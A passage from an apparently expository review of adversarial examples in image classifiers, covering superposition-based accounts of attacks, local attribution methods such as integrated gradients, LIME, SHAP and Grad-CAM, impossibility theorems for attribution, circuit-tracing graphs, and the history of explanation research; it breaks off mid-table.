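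The survey describes work by Bereska and colleagues (2025), who counted features differently and got a different result. They estimated the effective number of features from how evenly activation was spread over an autoencoder's entries. After adversarial training, this number tended to rise when the task was simple and the network had spare capacity, and to fall when the task was complex or capacity was limited. The claim that robust networks have less superposition therefore depends partly on how one counts features.

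Attacked images also activated more entries in Gorton and Lewis's autoencoders. In the last group of layers, an ordinary image activated 126 entries on average, while an image attacked with projected gradient descent activated 351. We would expect this if attacks work by slightly activating many features. However, the single-step attack raised the count only to 128. An autoencoder might also activate more entries because the activations are unlike those it was trained on, so the larger count alone does not show that interference caused the error.

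### Predicting the perturbation

In a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Stevinson's group used classifiers whose relevant directions can be read from the weights. In their artificial task, the input has one or more numbers for each class, and the correct label is the class whose numbers have the largest sum. They recalculated the correct label after every attack and counted the attack as successful only if the network's answer changed while the correct label stayed the same.

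The network multiplies the input x by a matrix E to get a shorter list, h = Ex, and calculates the logit of each class c as w_c · h. Class b leads class a by (w_b − w_a) · h. A perturbation δ changes h by Eδ, so it changes the lead by

(w_b − w_a) · Eδ = δ · Eᵀ(w_b − w_a),

where Eᵀ is the transpose of E. Among perturbations of the same L2 length, the one that points in the same direction as Eᵀ(w_b − w_a) raises the lead most. In the trained networks, the inputs for each class pushed h in roughly the direction from which the network read that class's logit. The best attack therefore changes each input in proportion to the overlap between its class's direction and w_b − w_a.

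An example from the paper shows how an attack can affect an unrelated class. Let the directions for class a and the target class b be (1, 0) and (0, 1), so that w_b − w_a is (−1, 1). If a third class has the direction (0.71, 0.71), its overlap with w_b − w_a is 0, and the best attack does not change its inputs. If its direction is (0.71, −0.71), the overlap is −1.41, and the best attack lowers its inputs by more than it raises those of b, which have an overlap of 1.

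The researchers used cosine similarity to compare this formula with attacks found by projected gradient descent. Cosine similarity is 1 for perturbations in the same direction and 0 for perturbations at right angles. The average similarity was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in ten dimensions, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random perturbations scored about 0. Adding a ReLU to the network hardly changed the results for the two larger sizes.

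This agreement is weaker evidence for superposition than it appears. In a linear network, Eᵀ(w_b − w_a) is the gradient of the lead, so a search that follows gradients should find something close to it whether or not the classes overlap. Shi and colleagues also caution that the formula alone does not show that superposition causes the vulnerability.

The experiments that varied the compression are more informative. When there were as many dimensions as classes, the networks learned directions at right angles, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. To change the answer, an attacker had to make another class's sum the largest, which also changed the correct label. With more classes than dimensions, robust accuracy fell steadily:

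| Robust accuracy with | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes | 3 classes | 4 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Five dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Adding classes increases both the crowding and the difficulty of the task, so the table doesn't completely separate the two effects. In another test, the researchers kept one class at right angles to the rest, which still overlapped with each other. Attacks between the overlapping classes left that class's inputs unchanged, as the formula predicts.

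### Why the same attack can fool two networks

The formula also helps explain geometrically why attacks transfer between networks. If one network's directions are a rotated copy of another's, all the overlaps are the same, so the best perturbation is too. Two networks can therefore share an attack even though their weights differ. If their overlaps differ, changes that reinforce each other in one network may cancel in the other.

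Stevinson and colleagues propose that the data determine how similar the overlaps are across networks. A network makes fewer errors if features that often occur together interfere less, so correlations in the data limit how it can arrange them. They tested this by training networks from different random starting points on three kinds of data, with seven classes in two dimensions. When the inputs were independent, the arrangements varied widely and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the classes were active in pairs, 33% transferred. When every class tended to be active with its neighbours in a fixed circular order, the networks learned almost the same arrangement and 98% transferred.

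This might explain why Szegedy and colleagues' adversarial images could fool networks trained on entirely different examples. Two sets of photographs of the same kinds of object have similar correlations, even if they share no photographs. But the experiment measured transfer only in toy networks. For image classifiers, the researchers instead compared the overlaps between class directions across training runs. The overlaps matched closely in networks trained only on CIFAR-10. But when training started from a network that had already learned from more than 14 million other photographs, the class directions were almost evenly spaced and their order varied at random between runs. That network was nearly 100% accurate. If attacks still transfer easily between such networks, the arrangement of their class directions cannot be the reason.

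### Image classifiers with a bottleneck

To test the account on photographs, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, self-attention networks that divide an image into patches, on CIFAR-10. They inserted a bottleneck layer of two to ten numbers just before the ten class logits. For each successful attack, they measured how much the perturbation raised or lowered each class's logit, then correlated this pattern with the one predicted from the overlaps between class directions. They left out the original and target classes because an attack has to lower the original class's logit and raise the target's, which would have inflated the correlation.

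| Bottleneck dimensions | Correlation with predicted pattern | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 58.7% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 79.0% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.4% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.3% | 13.8% |

All attacks had a budget of 2/255. The last column comes from a separate comparison in which accuracy on ordinary images was nearly the same.

The overlaps therefore predict attacks well in the tightest network and poorly in the most accurate one. The tightest network is also by far the least accurate on ordinary images, but lower accuracy does not cause the trend, because ResNet-50's correlation also fell, from 0.80 with two dimensions to 0.33 with ten, while its accuracy rose only from 94.5% to 97.2%. But the high correlations partly result from the design. With two dimensions, a network calculates all ten logits from the same two numbers,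 so an attack can hardly raise one logit without moving the others in a pattern set by the weights.

The last column is harder to reconcile with a broad version of the account. Widening the bottleneck to ten dimensions removed most of the predicted pattern, yet the network remained almost as easy to fool. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that adversarial vulnerability is not just a symptom of a weak network, because accuracy on images with ordinary damage, such as blur, rose from 50.2% to 77.2% as the bottleneck widened, while accuracy under attack barely changed. That is reasonable, but the same figures imply that something other than overlapping class directions makes the wider networks vulnerable. It could be superposition in earlier layers, which this experiment did not measure.

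A network without a deliberate bottleneck can also compress its data. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with increasing amounts of weight decay, a form of regularisation. The number of dimensions needed to describe 95% of the variation in the activations fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. The researchers warn that standard regularisation may therefore create vulnerability. Tanay and Griffin had found that stronger regularisation made linear classifiers safer by reducing the tilt of their boundaries. The two results do not directly conflict, because a higher correlation means that an attack's form is more predictable, not that the network is easier to fool.

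### Sufficient but not necessary

The toy experiments are good evidence that superposition can cause adversarial examples. Stevinson and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown it to be necessary, and earlier work suggests that it isn't. Goodfellow's classifier for 3s and 7s had adversarial examples even though it was a single weighted sum of pixels, with no hidden layer in which features could overlap. Stevinson and colleagues expect an attack to use whichever weakness requires the smallest perturbation, which may be superposition in heavily compressed networks and something else in others. Shi and colleagues also consider it unresolved how important superposition is in deep networks generally.

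Superposition and non-robust features could act together to produce adversarial examples. Elimadi proposes that adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, which reduces superposition because the network has fewer features to store. In his toy study, some networks dropped all 70 weak features, and the strong features they kept interfered less with one another and often pointed in nearly opposite directions. A network trained in the ordinary way dropped none of the weak features at the two settings where features were rarest.

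Elimadi's paper is a single-author preprint, and he built the split between strong and weak features into the data. The result shows that a network will discard features it cannot protect, but it does not show that the non-robust features of photographs are the ones in superposition.

Stevinson and colleagues, by contrast, argue that robustness depends on how a network stores a feature. The same feature could be robust if its direction is at right angles to the directions that decide the label, and fragile if it overlaps with them. To test one idea against the other, researchers would have to change how a real classifier stores a feature without changing the data, which they cannot yet do.

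### What interference means for one picture

In one of Stevinson and colleagues' examples, an attack made a vision transformer label a truck as a car. The perturbation also raised the logit for "ship" and lowered the one for "horse". The overlaps between class directions predict this pattern, so the researchers can explain why the attack affected those two classes. But nothing in the picture resembles a horse or a ship, and a person who asks why the truck was labelled a car would hardly expect the answer to involve either.

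Gorton and Lewis think perturbations may look like noise because they combine patterns for many features whose only connection is that their directions overlap with the target's. They also say that false activations in one layer can set off more in the next, so errors can build up through the network.

To explain the panda in this way, someone would need to know the features in every layer of GoogLeNet. Sparse autoencoders might help find them. In a preliminary test on a large vision transformer, Stevinson and colleagues replaced the activations of one layer at a time with an autoencoder's reconstruction. For three of the four layers tested, the network still misclassified at least 98% of the attacked images, so the reconstructions had kept most of what made the attacks work. But the autoencoders had 49,152 entries per layer, and if an attack works through many small overlaps, a faithful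 explanation of one wrong label might have to list hundreds of these entries, each with a tiny effect and no obvious connection to a gibbon.

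## How does a local method explain one prediction?

Even if networks do rely on non-robust features, knowing this is not enough to identify which ones made the network classify the panda as a gibbon. That requires examining the individual prediction.

Local methods start from the single case and calculate how much each part of the picture contributed to the output. There are several reasonable definitions of a contribution, so two methods can give different numbers for the same prediction without either being miscalculated. The main methods answer these questions:

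| Method | Question |
|---|---|
| Gradient saliency map | Which pixels would change the score most if each changed slightly? |
| Integrated gradients | How much of the difference in score between this picture and a blank one is due to each pixel? |
| LIME | Which few regions best predict how the score changes when parts of this picture disappear? |
| SHAP | How much does each feature add to the score, averaged over every order in which the features could appear? |
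| Grad-CAM | Where in the picture are the patterns, found by a late layer, that raise the score? |
| Deletion mask | What is the smallest region whose removal makes the score collapse? |

An invented classifier makes the differences easier to see. Its panda score depends on how clearly ears (e), eye patches (p) and bamboo (b) appear in a picture, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

score = e + 2p + 3ep + 3pb

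Because of the two products, eye patches add more to the score when ears or bamboo are also visible. The score is 9 when everything is visible and 0 when nothing is.

### Gradients and integrated gradients

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, drew the gradient of a class's logit as a map. If S is the logit, the map's value at each pixel is

M = max |∂S/∂x|, taken over the pixel's three colour values x.

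The absolute value discards the sign, so the map does not show whether raising a colour value would raise or lower the logit.

For the invented classifier, the gradient with everything visible is 4 for ears (1 + 3p), 8 for eye patches (2 + 3e + 3b) and 3 for bamboo (3p). These are rates of change, not shares of the score. They add up to 15 instead of the score of 9 because each product is counted twice, once for each of its features.

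Gradients can also miss an input that affected the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network that computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Its output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit, although the output would have been 0 if x were 0.

Their method, integrated gradients, avoids this by following the gradient all the way from a baseline x′, which for images is usually solid black:

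IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

In practice, a program fades the picture in from the baseline in 20 to 300 steps and computes the gradient at each step. For each pixel, it averages the gradients and multiplies that average by the pixel's total change. In the flat example, the gradient is 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, and 0 as it goes from 1 to 2. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the change of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the whole change in output.

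As the three parts of the panda picture fade in together, the gradient for ears rises from 1 to 4, for eye patches from 2 to 8, and for bamboo from 0 to 3. The averages are 2.5, 5 and 1.5, which add up to 9. With integrated gradients, the attributions always sum to the difference between the output for the picture and the output for the baseline, a property called completeness.

Sundararajan and his co-authors justified integrated gradients by axioms because they could not find a satisfactory experimental test. For example, if removing highly rated pixels fails to lower the network's score, the attribution may be wrong, or the network may be reacting oddly to a damaged picture. They proved that among methods that add up gradients along a single path, only the one that uses the straight path always gives equal credit to interchangeable inputs with equal values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*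 (2026) cautions that such proofs fix the class of methods and the path in advance, so integrated gradients still depends on assumptions.

### LIME

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), needs no gradient and works with any classifier. For a picture, it follows these steps:

1. Divide the picture into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
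2. Make many copies with random patches greyed out, and run the classifier on each.
3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance D from the original, π = exp(−D²/σ²).
4. Find the weighted sum of patches that best predicts the classifier's outputs, using at most K patches.

The last step minimises the sum of π(f − g)² over all the copies, where f is the classifier's output for a copy and g is the simple model's prediction for it. The simple model's weights are the explanation, and the limit K keeps it short enough for a person to read.

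The width σ determines what counts as close to the picture, and changing it can change the answer considerably. In the invented example, the picture has only eight possible copies. If we count them all equally, the best fit gives ears 2.5, eye patches 5 and bamboo 1.5. If we count only the whole picture and the three copies with one part missing, the best fit gives 4, 8 and 3. The first fit also predicts a score of 7.5 for the whole picture, while the classifier's score is 9. With K set to 2, the explanation would leave out bamboo.

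Ribeiro's team recognised that LIME cannot explain some behaviour. For example, no list of patches can explain why a classifier labels sepia photographs "retro". A classifier may also be so non-linear around the picture that no weighted sum fits it well, but LIME can at least measure the poor fit on its own samples and report it. LIME was also slow, taking about ten minutes to explain one prediction by Google's Inception network.

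### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's earnings among its members. To apply them to a prediction, one reveals the features one at a time and credits each with the change in score when it appears. The credit depends on the order, so one averages over all the orders. For three features there are six:

| Order of appearance | Ears | Eye patches | Bamboo |
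|---|---|---|---|
| Ears, eye patches, bamboo | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Ears, bamboo, eye patches | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| Eye patches, ears, bamboo | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Eye patches, bamboo, ears | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Bamboo, ears, eye patches | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| Bamboo, eye patches, ears | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Average | 2.5 | 5 | 1.5 |

Every row adds up to 9, so the averages do too. The general formula groups together the orders in which the same set of features S comes before feature i:

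φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that does not contain i, and n is the number of features. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i.

The averages match integrated gradients here because the features interact only in pairs, and both methods split a pair's joint effect equally. In other cases, the two methods disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of 0 for both. If the inputs are 1 and 3, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first, because only changes to the smaller input affect the output along the path from the baseline. Shapley values give each input half. The researchers consider the choice between the two answers somewhat subjective.

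*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) adapted Shapley values to machine learning as SHAP. A classifier usually cannot run with a feature missing, so SHAP averages the output over the values the missing features might have had. Lundberg and Lee showed that Shapley values are the only attributions of their type that add up to the output, give nothing to missing features, and never fall when a change to the model makes a feature contribute more.

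LIME's usual weights do not guarantee these properties, as the prediction of 7.5 shows. Lundberg and Lee worked out which weights do. Their version of LIME, Kernel SHAP, gives infinite weight to the full picture and the empty one, which forces the simple model to match the classifier exactly on both. For the invented classifier, it gives equal weight to the six copies in between, and the resulting values are 2.5, 5 and 1.5, which add up to 9.

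The number of feature combinations doubles with each added feature, so three features have eight and twenty image patches have more than a million. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes ways to compute Shapley values without evaluating every combination, such as sampling combinations, fitting a regression, and using shortcuts for particular kinds of model. Most published SHAP values for images are therefore estimates.

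### Grad-CAM and deletion masks

Grad-CAM works on the last convolutional layer of a network instead of the pixels. This layer consists of many small grids, each recording how strongly one pattern appears in each part of the picture. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, chose it because its patterns are complex enough to include parts of objects, yet it still keeps track of where they are. The method has two steps:

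αₖ = average over all cells of ∂y/∂Aᵏ

map = ReLU( Σ αₖAᵏ ), summed over every grid k

Here y is the class's logit and Aᵏ is the k-th grid. The first step weights each pattern by how much it raises or lowers the logit. The second step adds up the weighted patterns in each cell. Suppose a cell contains an ear pattern at strength 2 with weight 0.5, and a wheel pattern at strength 3 with weight −0.2. The cell's value is 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4. The researchers added the ReLU to show only evidence for the class.

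In a picture of a cat and a dog, Grad-CAM highlights the cat for the label "tiger cat" and the dog for "boxer", while some finer gradient-based maps look nearly the same for both labels. But in two of the networks Selvaraju's group used, Grad-CAM's map has only 14 by 14 cells. It can locate the cat but is too coarse to show whether the stripes were the reason for "tiger cat". The researchers recover such details by multiplying Grad-CAM's map by one of the finer maps.

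A deletion mask shows what happens when part of the picture is gone. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, give each pixel u a number m(u) from 0 (delete) to 1 (keep), and search for the mask that minimises

λ · Σ (1 − m(u)) + f(picture with mask m applied).

The first term penalises large deletions, and the second is the class's probability after the deletion. Deleting can mean blurring, adding noise or filling in a constant colour. In the invented classifier, removing the eye patches lowers the score from 9 to 1, while removing the ears lowers it to 5 and removing the bamboo lowers it to 6, so a small mask would cover the eye patches.

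Because the mask edits the picture, anyone can check the result. Another method had highlighted the back bumper of a truck, but when Fong and Vedaldi blurred the bumper, the probability of "truck" rose from 0.717 to 0.850. By this test, the network did not need the bumper to recognise the truck.

The search for a mask can turn into an adversarial attack, since both use gradients to find a change that lowers a class's score. One mask formed swirls along the rim of a cup, and another added sharp patterns to the sky instead of deleting the pole whose classification it was meant to explain. Fong and Vedaldi prevent this by computing the mask on a grid of 28 by 28 cells, penalising abrupt changes, and shifting the picture slightly at each step so that the mask cannot depend on exact pixel positions. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) also fixes the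 mask's area in advance, which removes the need to balance size against effect. Because these masks are smooth, they cannot trace a perturbation that varies from pixel to pixel.

### An exact explanation with 1,000 parts

A local method can fully and exactly explain the effect of the attack on the 1,000-input classifier that illustrated Goodfellow's linear account. The attacker changed each input by 0.01 in the direction opposite to the sign of its weight, which was +0.1 or −0.1. For a linear model, integrated gradients and SHAP both give each input an attribution equal to its weight times its change from the baseline, which here is the original picture. Each input therefore receives −0.001, and the thousand attributions add up to the full change in the classifier's output, −1.0.

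Each input accounts for 0.1% of the change, so any ten together account for 1%, and there is no reason to list one set of ten over another. The saliency map is a uniform grey because every weight has the same size. Grouping the inputs into 20 blocks of 50 does not help, because every block accounts for 5%.

The explanation is as faithful as possible because it reports exactly what the model did, but it doesn't help a person understand the prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues remark that no user can be expected to do so if hundreds or thousands of features contribute significantly, even with every weight available. We can summarise the attack by saying that every input moved slightly against its weight, but that is true of every picture attacked this way, so the summary only restates the general mechanism.

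Real networks have gradient entries of different sizes, so some pixels matter more than others, but this may not be enough to make a short explanation possible. Suppose a classifier is roughly linear around a photograph with 150,528 numbers, its gradient entries follow a bell curve, and the attacker shifts every number by the same amount. The 1% of numbers with the largest gradient entries, about 1,500, would then account for less than 4% of the change in the classifier's output. Attributions could be more concentrated in practice, and a short explanation is possible only if they are.

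### Baselines, samples and noisy gradients

Most photographs do not come with an unaltered original to use as the baseline, so users have to choose one. In integrated gradients, a pixel with the same value in the picture and the baseline gets an attribution of zero, however the network uses it. With the usual black baseline, a panda's black ears and eye patches get almost no attribution. A white baseline would have the same effect on its white face.

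Methods that hide features must similarly choose what to replace them with, because the network also reacts to a grey patch or a blur. Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that combining a picture with a baseline could distort Shapley values when the result is unlike anything in the training data. Sampling also makes explanations vary somewhat between runs, though Ribeiro's team considers LIME fairly robust to this.

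The gradient can be erratic too. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) calculated how similar a network's gradients are at two inputs. In a plain ReLU network with random starting weights, the correlation halves with each layer, so after ten layers it is about 0.001. They also plotted the gradient of a 24-layer network along a line of inputs, and it looked like white noise. Gradients stay much more correlated in residual networks, which have shortcuts around their layers. For 100 layers, the calculated correlation is 0.7 at one setting of the shortcuts and 0.1 at another.

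These results apply to untrained networks, and Balduzzi's group expects the problem to lessen during training. They also concern differences between inputs, not between the pixels of one image. Still, Sotoudeh and Thakur found that the gradients of trained networks change greatly between an image and its adversarial version. A saliency map can therefore accurately show the gradient for one image but be a poor guide to a slightly different one.

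### Impossibility theorems

Even an exact attribution can fail to show whether increasing a feature would raise or lower the model's output. Suppose a loan model has one feature, with a baseline of 0 and a value of 2 for a particular applicant. The model's output is 0 at the baseline and 1 for the applicant, so any complete method has to give the feature an attribution of 1. Between those points, the output might rise steadily, or it might rise to 2 halfway and then fall to 1. Raising the feature a little more would help the applicant in the first case and hurt in the second, but the attribution is the same in both.

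Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this happens with any number of features. Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. Linear here means that if a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each attribution depends only on that feature's function. For any attribution and any behaviour near the input, there is a model that has both. Any rule that uses the attribution to decide whether the output is rising or falling therefore does no better than a coin toss in the worst case. Its worst-case chances of recognising a rising model and a falling one add up to at most 1.

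The theorem applies only to a sufficiently varied class of models, such as ReLU networks of reasonable size, and a baseline outside the range of changes in question. It does not apply to linear models, for which most methods give the right answer. A plain gradient gives the right answer for small enough changes, even though it lacks completeness.

People do draw conclusions that the theorem shows to be unreliable. Bilodeau and colleagues cite Liu, Rizzo and colleagues (2021), who studied cancer trials and took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. In general, a feature can have an attribution of zero and still affect the output.

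A worst case may be rare in practice, so Bilodeau's group also tested trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, recorded the effect, and checked whether the attributions predicted it. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on images. The image results are weaker evidence against these methods than they seem, because each feature was a single pixel and people usually read a heat map by region.

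The researchers recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then testing the model directly. To find out whether a 5% change in a feature can move the output by more than 1%, one can try many values. By their formula, if a model's output changes no faster than its inputs, five random trials detect such an effect in one feature more than 90% of the time. Ten features that may act together require about 20,000 trials, and the number grows exponentially with the number of features, which rules out the method for whole photographs.

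Later papers have looked for ways around such limits. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) presents a result it calls bleaker than Bilodeau's: attributions to single features can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features. It also proves that attributions to groups of features can succeed where those to single features fail. In the invented classifier, for instance, such a method could credit the term 3ep to ears and eye patches together instead of dividing it. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that when features carry overlapping information, equally good models may rely on different ones, so no ranking of those features can be faithful to each model, the same for all models, and complete at once. Its partial remedy is to average over many models, which makes the ranking more stable but doesn't explain why one particular network classified a panda as a gibbon.

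Attributions are still meaningful as they are defined, because the theorem concerns something else, namely what would happen if a feature changed. For an adversarial example, the unaltered original is a natural baseline, and completeness then means that the attributions account for the whole change in score caused by the attack. The theorem does not cover changes large enough to reach that baseline. But this use of attributions requires both images, and the result may have 150,528 entries.

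### Attribution graphs for language models

The methods so far link inputs directly to outputs. In March 2025, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published *Circuit Tracing*, which describes how to draw the steps in between for a single prompt to a language model. Such a model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. The drawing is called an attribution graph, and it takes five steps to make:

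1. Train a substitute for the model's MLP layers, the parts that process each token separately. The substitute has up to 30 million features, of which about a hundred are active per token. As with sparse autoencoders, the aim is for each feature to stand for something a person can name.
2. Run the model on the prompt. Fix its attention patterns, which control how information moves between tokens, at the values they took, along with its normalisation factors. Add a correction for every error the substitute makes.
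3. Draw an arrow from each active feature to the later ones it affects. Its strength is the first feature's activation times the weight between the two. Because of the fixed values, the arrows into a feature add up exactly to its input.
4. Remove the parts with little influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and 80% of the explained behaviour.
5. Change some features in the original model and check that the effects match the graph.

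One prompt ended partway through an acronym, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and the model completed it with "DAG". The graph shows three main paths, starting at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each passes through features for saying that word's first letter, and these lead to a feature for saying "DAG". This explains more than highlighting the three words would, because it also shows how the model used them.

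With the corrections, the substitute always gives the same output as the original for that prompt. Ameisen's team points out that the two may still work differently, so the fifth step is needed to test the graphs. The test results generally agreed with the graphs, with some deviations. Without corrections, the largest substitute for a small 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the model in 50% of cases, on prompts where the model was right but less than 80% confident. That figure measures the quality of the substitute, not the share of prompts that the graphs explain.

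The graphs also don't show why attention moved information from one token to another. "National" has hardly any influence in the acronym graph, and the researchers suspect that it acts mainly through attention. Even after the fourth step, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows, so a person still has to group and interpret the features. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the method available for other companies' open models two months later. Anthropic's researchers said the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

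## Did adversarial examples lead researchers to local explanation?

Most of the methods for explaining single predictions appeared between 2013 and 2017, just as adversarial examples were becoming a major research topic. Adversarial examples could plausibly have led to these methods, because a network that labels a panda a gibbon seems to need explaining. If they did, the methods should have come after the discovery of adversarial examples, and their inventors should have given it as a reason for their work.

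### Explaining single decisions before 2013

Four years before Szegedy and colleagues named adversarial examples, *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) proposed using the gradient of a class's probability to explain a prediction. Baehrens and colleagues wanted local explanations, and the usual methods of the time gave only global ones.

Their main application was drug discovery, where a compound should not cause mutations in DNA. They trained a classifier on 2,000 chemical compounds, using counts of 142 molecular substructures as features, and computed gradients for another 4,512. The gradients showed that adding more of a substructure would generally raise the predicted risk for nine of the ten substructures known to cause mutations, and lower it for all five known to be protective. Substructures called epoxides usually make a compound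 more likely to cause mutations, but in steroids their gradient was just below zero, an exception that a ranking over all compounds would miss. Chemists had reported in 1983 that steroids are immune to this effect of epoxides.

Baehrens and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell handwritten 2s from 8s, then changed each digit in steps along the gradient towards the other class. In some of the 2s, this filled in the strokes that would complete an 8. An attacker changes an image in much the same way but has to keep the change small, while these researchers wanted people to see it. They took the gradient from a smoother model that imitated the classifier, which may be one reason the changes were easy to interpret.

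Other local methods also have precursors from before December 2013. By 2010, Štrumbelj and Kononenko were using game theory to explain individual classifications, as SHAP does. In 1996, Craven and Shavlik fitted decision trees to the predictions of neural networks. LIME also fits a simple model to a classifier's predictions, but only around one input. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (November 2013), Zeiler and Fergus covered parts of a picture to see which parts affected a classifier's output, a forerunner of deletion masks. They argued that without a clear understanding of why networks work, researchers can improve them only by trial and error.

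### Two papers in one month

Saliency maps and the paper that named adversarial examples both appeared in December 2013, so neither is likely to have prompted the other. Simonyan and colleagues wanted to know what aspects of visual appearance a network had captured. They also used their maps to locate objects in a competition. Their error rate was 46.4%, compared with the winner's 29.9%, but they had trained their network without data on where the objects were in the pictures.

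Simonyan's team did not mention adversarial examples, but they came close to describing an attack. They wrote that the gradient indicates which pixels need to change least to affect the score most, and an attacker wants to find the same pixels. The team expected these pixels to lie on the object.

There is better evidence of influence in the opposite direction, that adversarial examples came partly out of research on interpreting networks. Szegedy and colleagues first examined what individual neurons respond to, and found that random combinations of neurons were as easy to interpret as single ones. They thought that inspecting single neurons had been of little use except to confirm existing intuitions. They then studied the behaviour of the network as a whole, citing the 2009 work on explaining individual decisions as an example of what such an analysis can do. Two of the researchers had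 already studied how to visualise networks, Fergus with Zeiler and Erhan in a 2009 report.

### The reasons researchers gave

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced a method that passes a score back through the network, dividing each neuron's share among its inputs. Bach and colleagues wanted human experts to be able to verify a classifier's decisions, and argued that knowing where in the picture something occurs is sometimes more useful than a simple yes or no. They briefly mentioned research that creates "counter-intuitive examples", which probably means adversarial examples, but they presented it as a different way of understanding networks, not as a reason for their method. One of them, Klaus-Robert Müller, had also worked on the 2009 paper.

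Ribeiro and colleagues do not mention adversarial examples in the paper that introduced LIME. They write about trust, and distinguish trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model enough to deploy it. Test accuracy can be misleading. In one case they cite, a patient's ID number was strongly correlated with the correct answer in both the training and validation data. A model could score well by using the number and then fail on new patients.

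Their own example was a classifier that sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". It classified about 94% of the test posts correctly, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", from the message headers. That word occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. The classifier was only 57.3% accurate on a new collection of religious and atheist websites. A second version, trained without many of the misleading words, scored lower on the original test (88.6%) but higher on the websites (69.0%). Anyone choosing by test accuracy would have picked the worse classifier, but most people who saw explanations picked the better one.

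Selvaraju and colleagues, who developed Grad-CAM, also wanted to help users decide how far to trust a network and help researchers find its weaknesses. They complained that the systems of the time failed without warning or explanation. That complaint fits adversarial examples well, but they discussed adversarial examples only later in the paper, as one of several tests of Grad-CAM's maps.

The three methods from 2017 came from more theoretical concerns. For integrated gradients, Sundararajan and colleagues borrowed axioms from the economics of cost sharing, so that users could rule out errors caused by the attribution method itself. Fong and Vedaldi thought that researchers lacked a formal account of what it means to explain a classifier. They tested their deletion masks on adversarial images but did not develop the method for that purpose. Lundberg and Lee noted that the most accurate models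 are often so complex that even experts struggle to interpret them. They also wanted to clarify how the many existing explanation methods were related.

| Date | Method | Researchers | Role of adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2009 | Gradients as explanations | Baehrens and colleagues | None; four years before they had the name |
| December 2013 | Saliency maps | Simonyan and colleagues | Not mentioned |
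| July 2015 | Layer-wise relevance propagation | Bach and colleagues | Probably mentioned as related work |
| February 2016 | LIME | Ribeiro and colleagues | Not mentioned |
| October 2016 | Grad-CAM | Selvaraju and colleagues | Used as a test |
| March 2017 | Integrated gradients | Sundararajan and colleagues | Not among the main reasons |
| April 2017 | Deletion masks | Fong and Vedaldi | Used as a test |
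| May 2017 | SHAP | Lundberg and Lee | Not among the main reasons |

The reasons researchers state in their papers are imperfect evidence of their motives. They write introductions partly to persuade reviewers, and a famous puzzle can attract them to a subject without appearing in their papers. But their citations also suggest that local explanation methods developed from earlier explanation work, separately from adversarial examples. Simonyan's team credits the 2009 paper with a similar technique, Ribeiro's team compared LIME with the 2009 method, and Selvaraju's team modelled its tests of trust on LIME's.

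### Huskies, wolves and snow

The best-known experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues shows the kind of failure they had in mind. They deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

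They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. Eight predictions were correct, but the classifier had mistaken a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked. After seeing LIME's explanations for the same pictures, they answered again:

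| Students who | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
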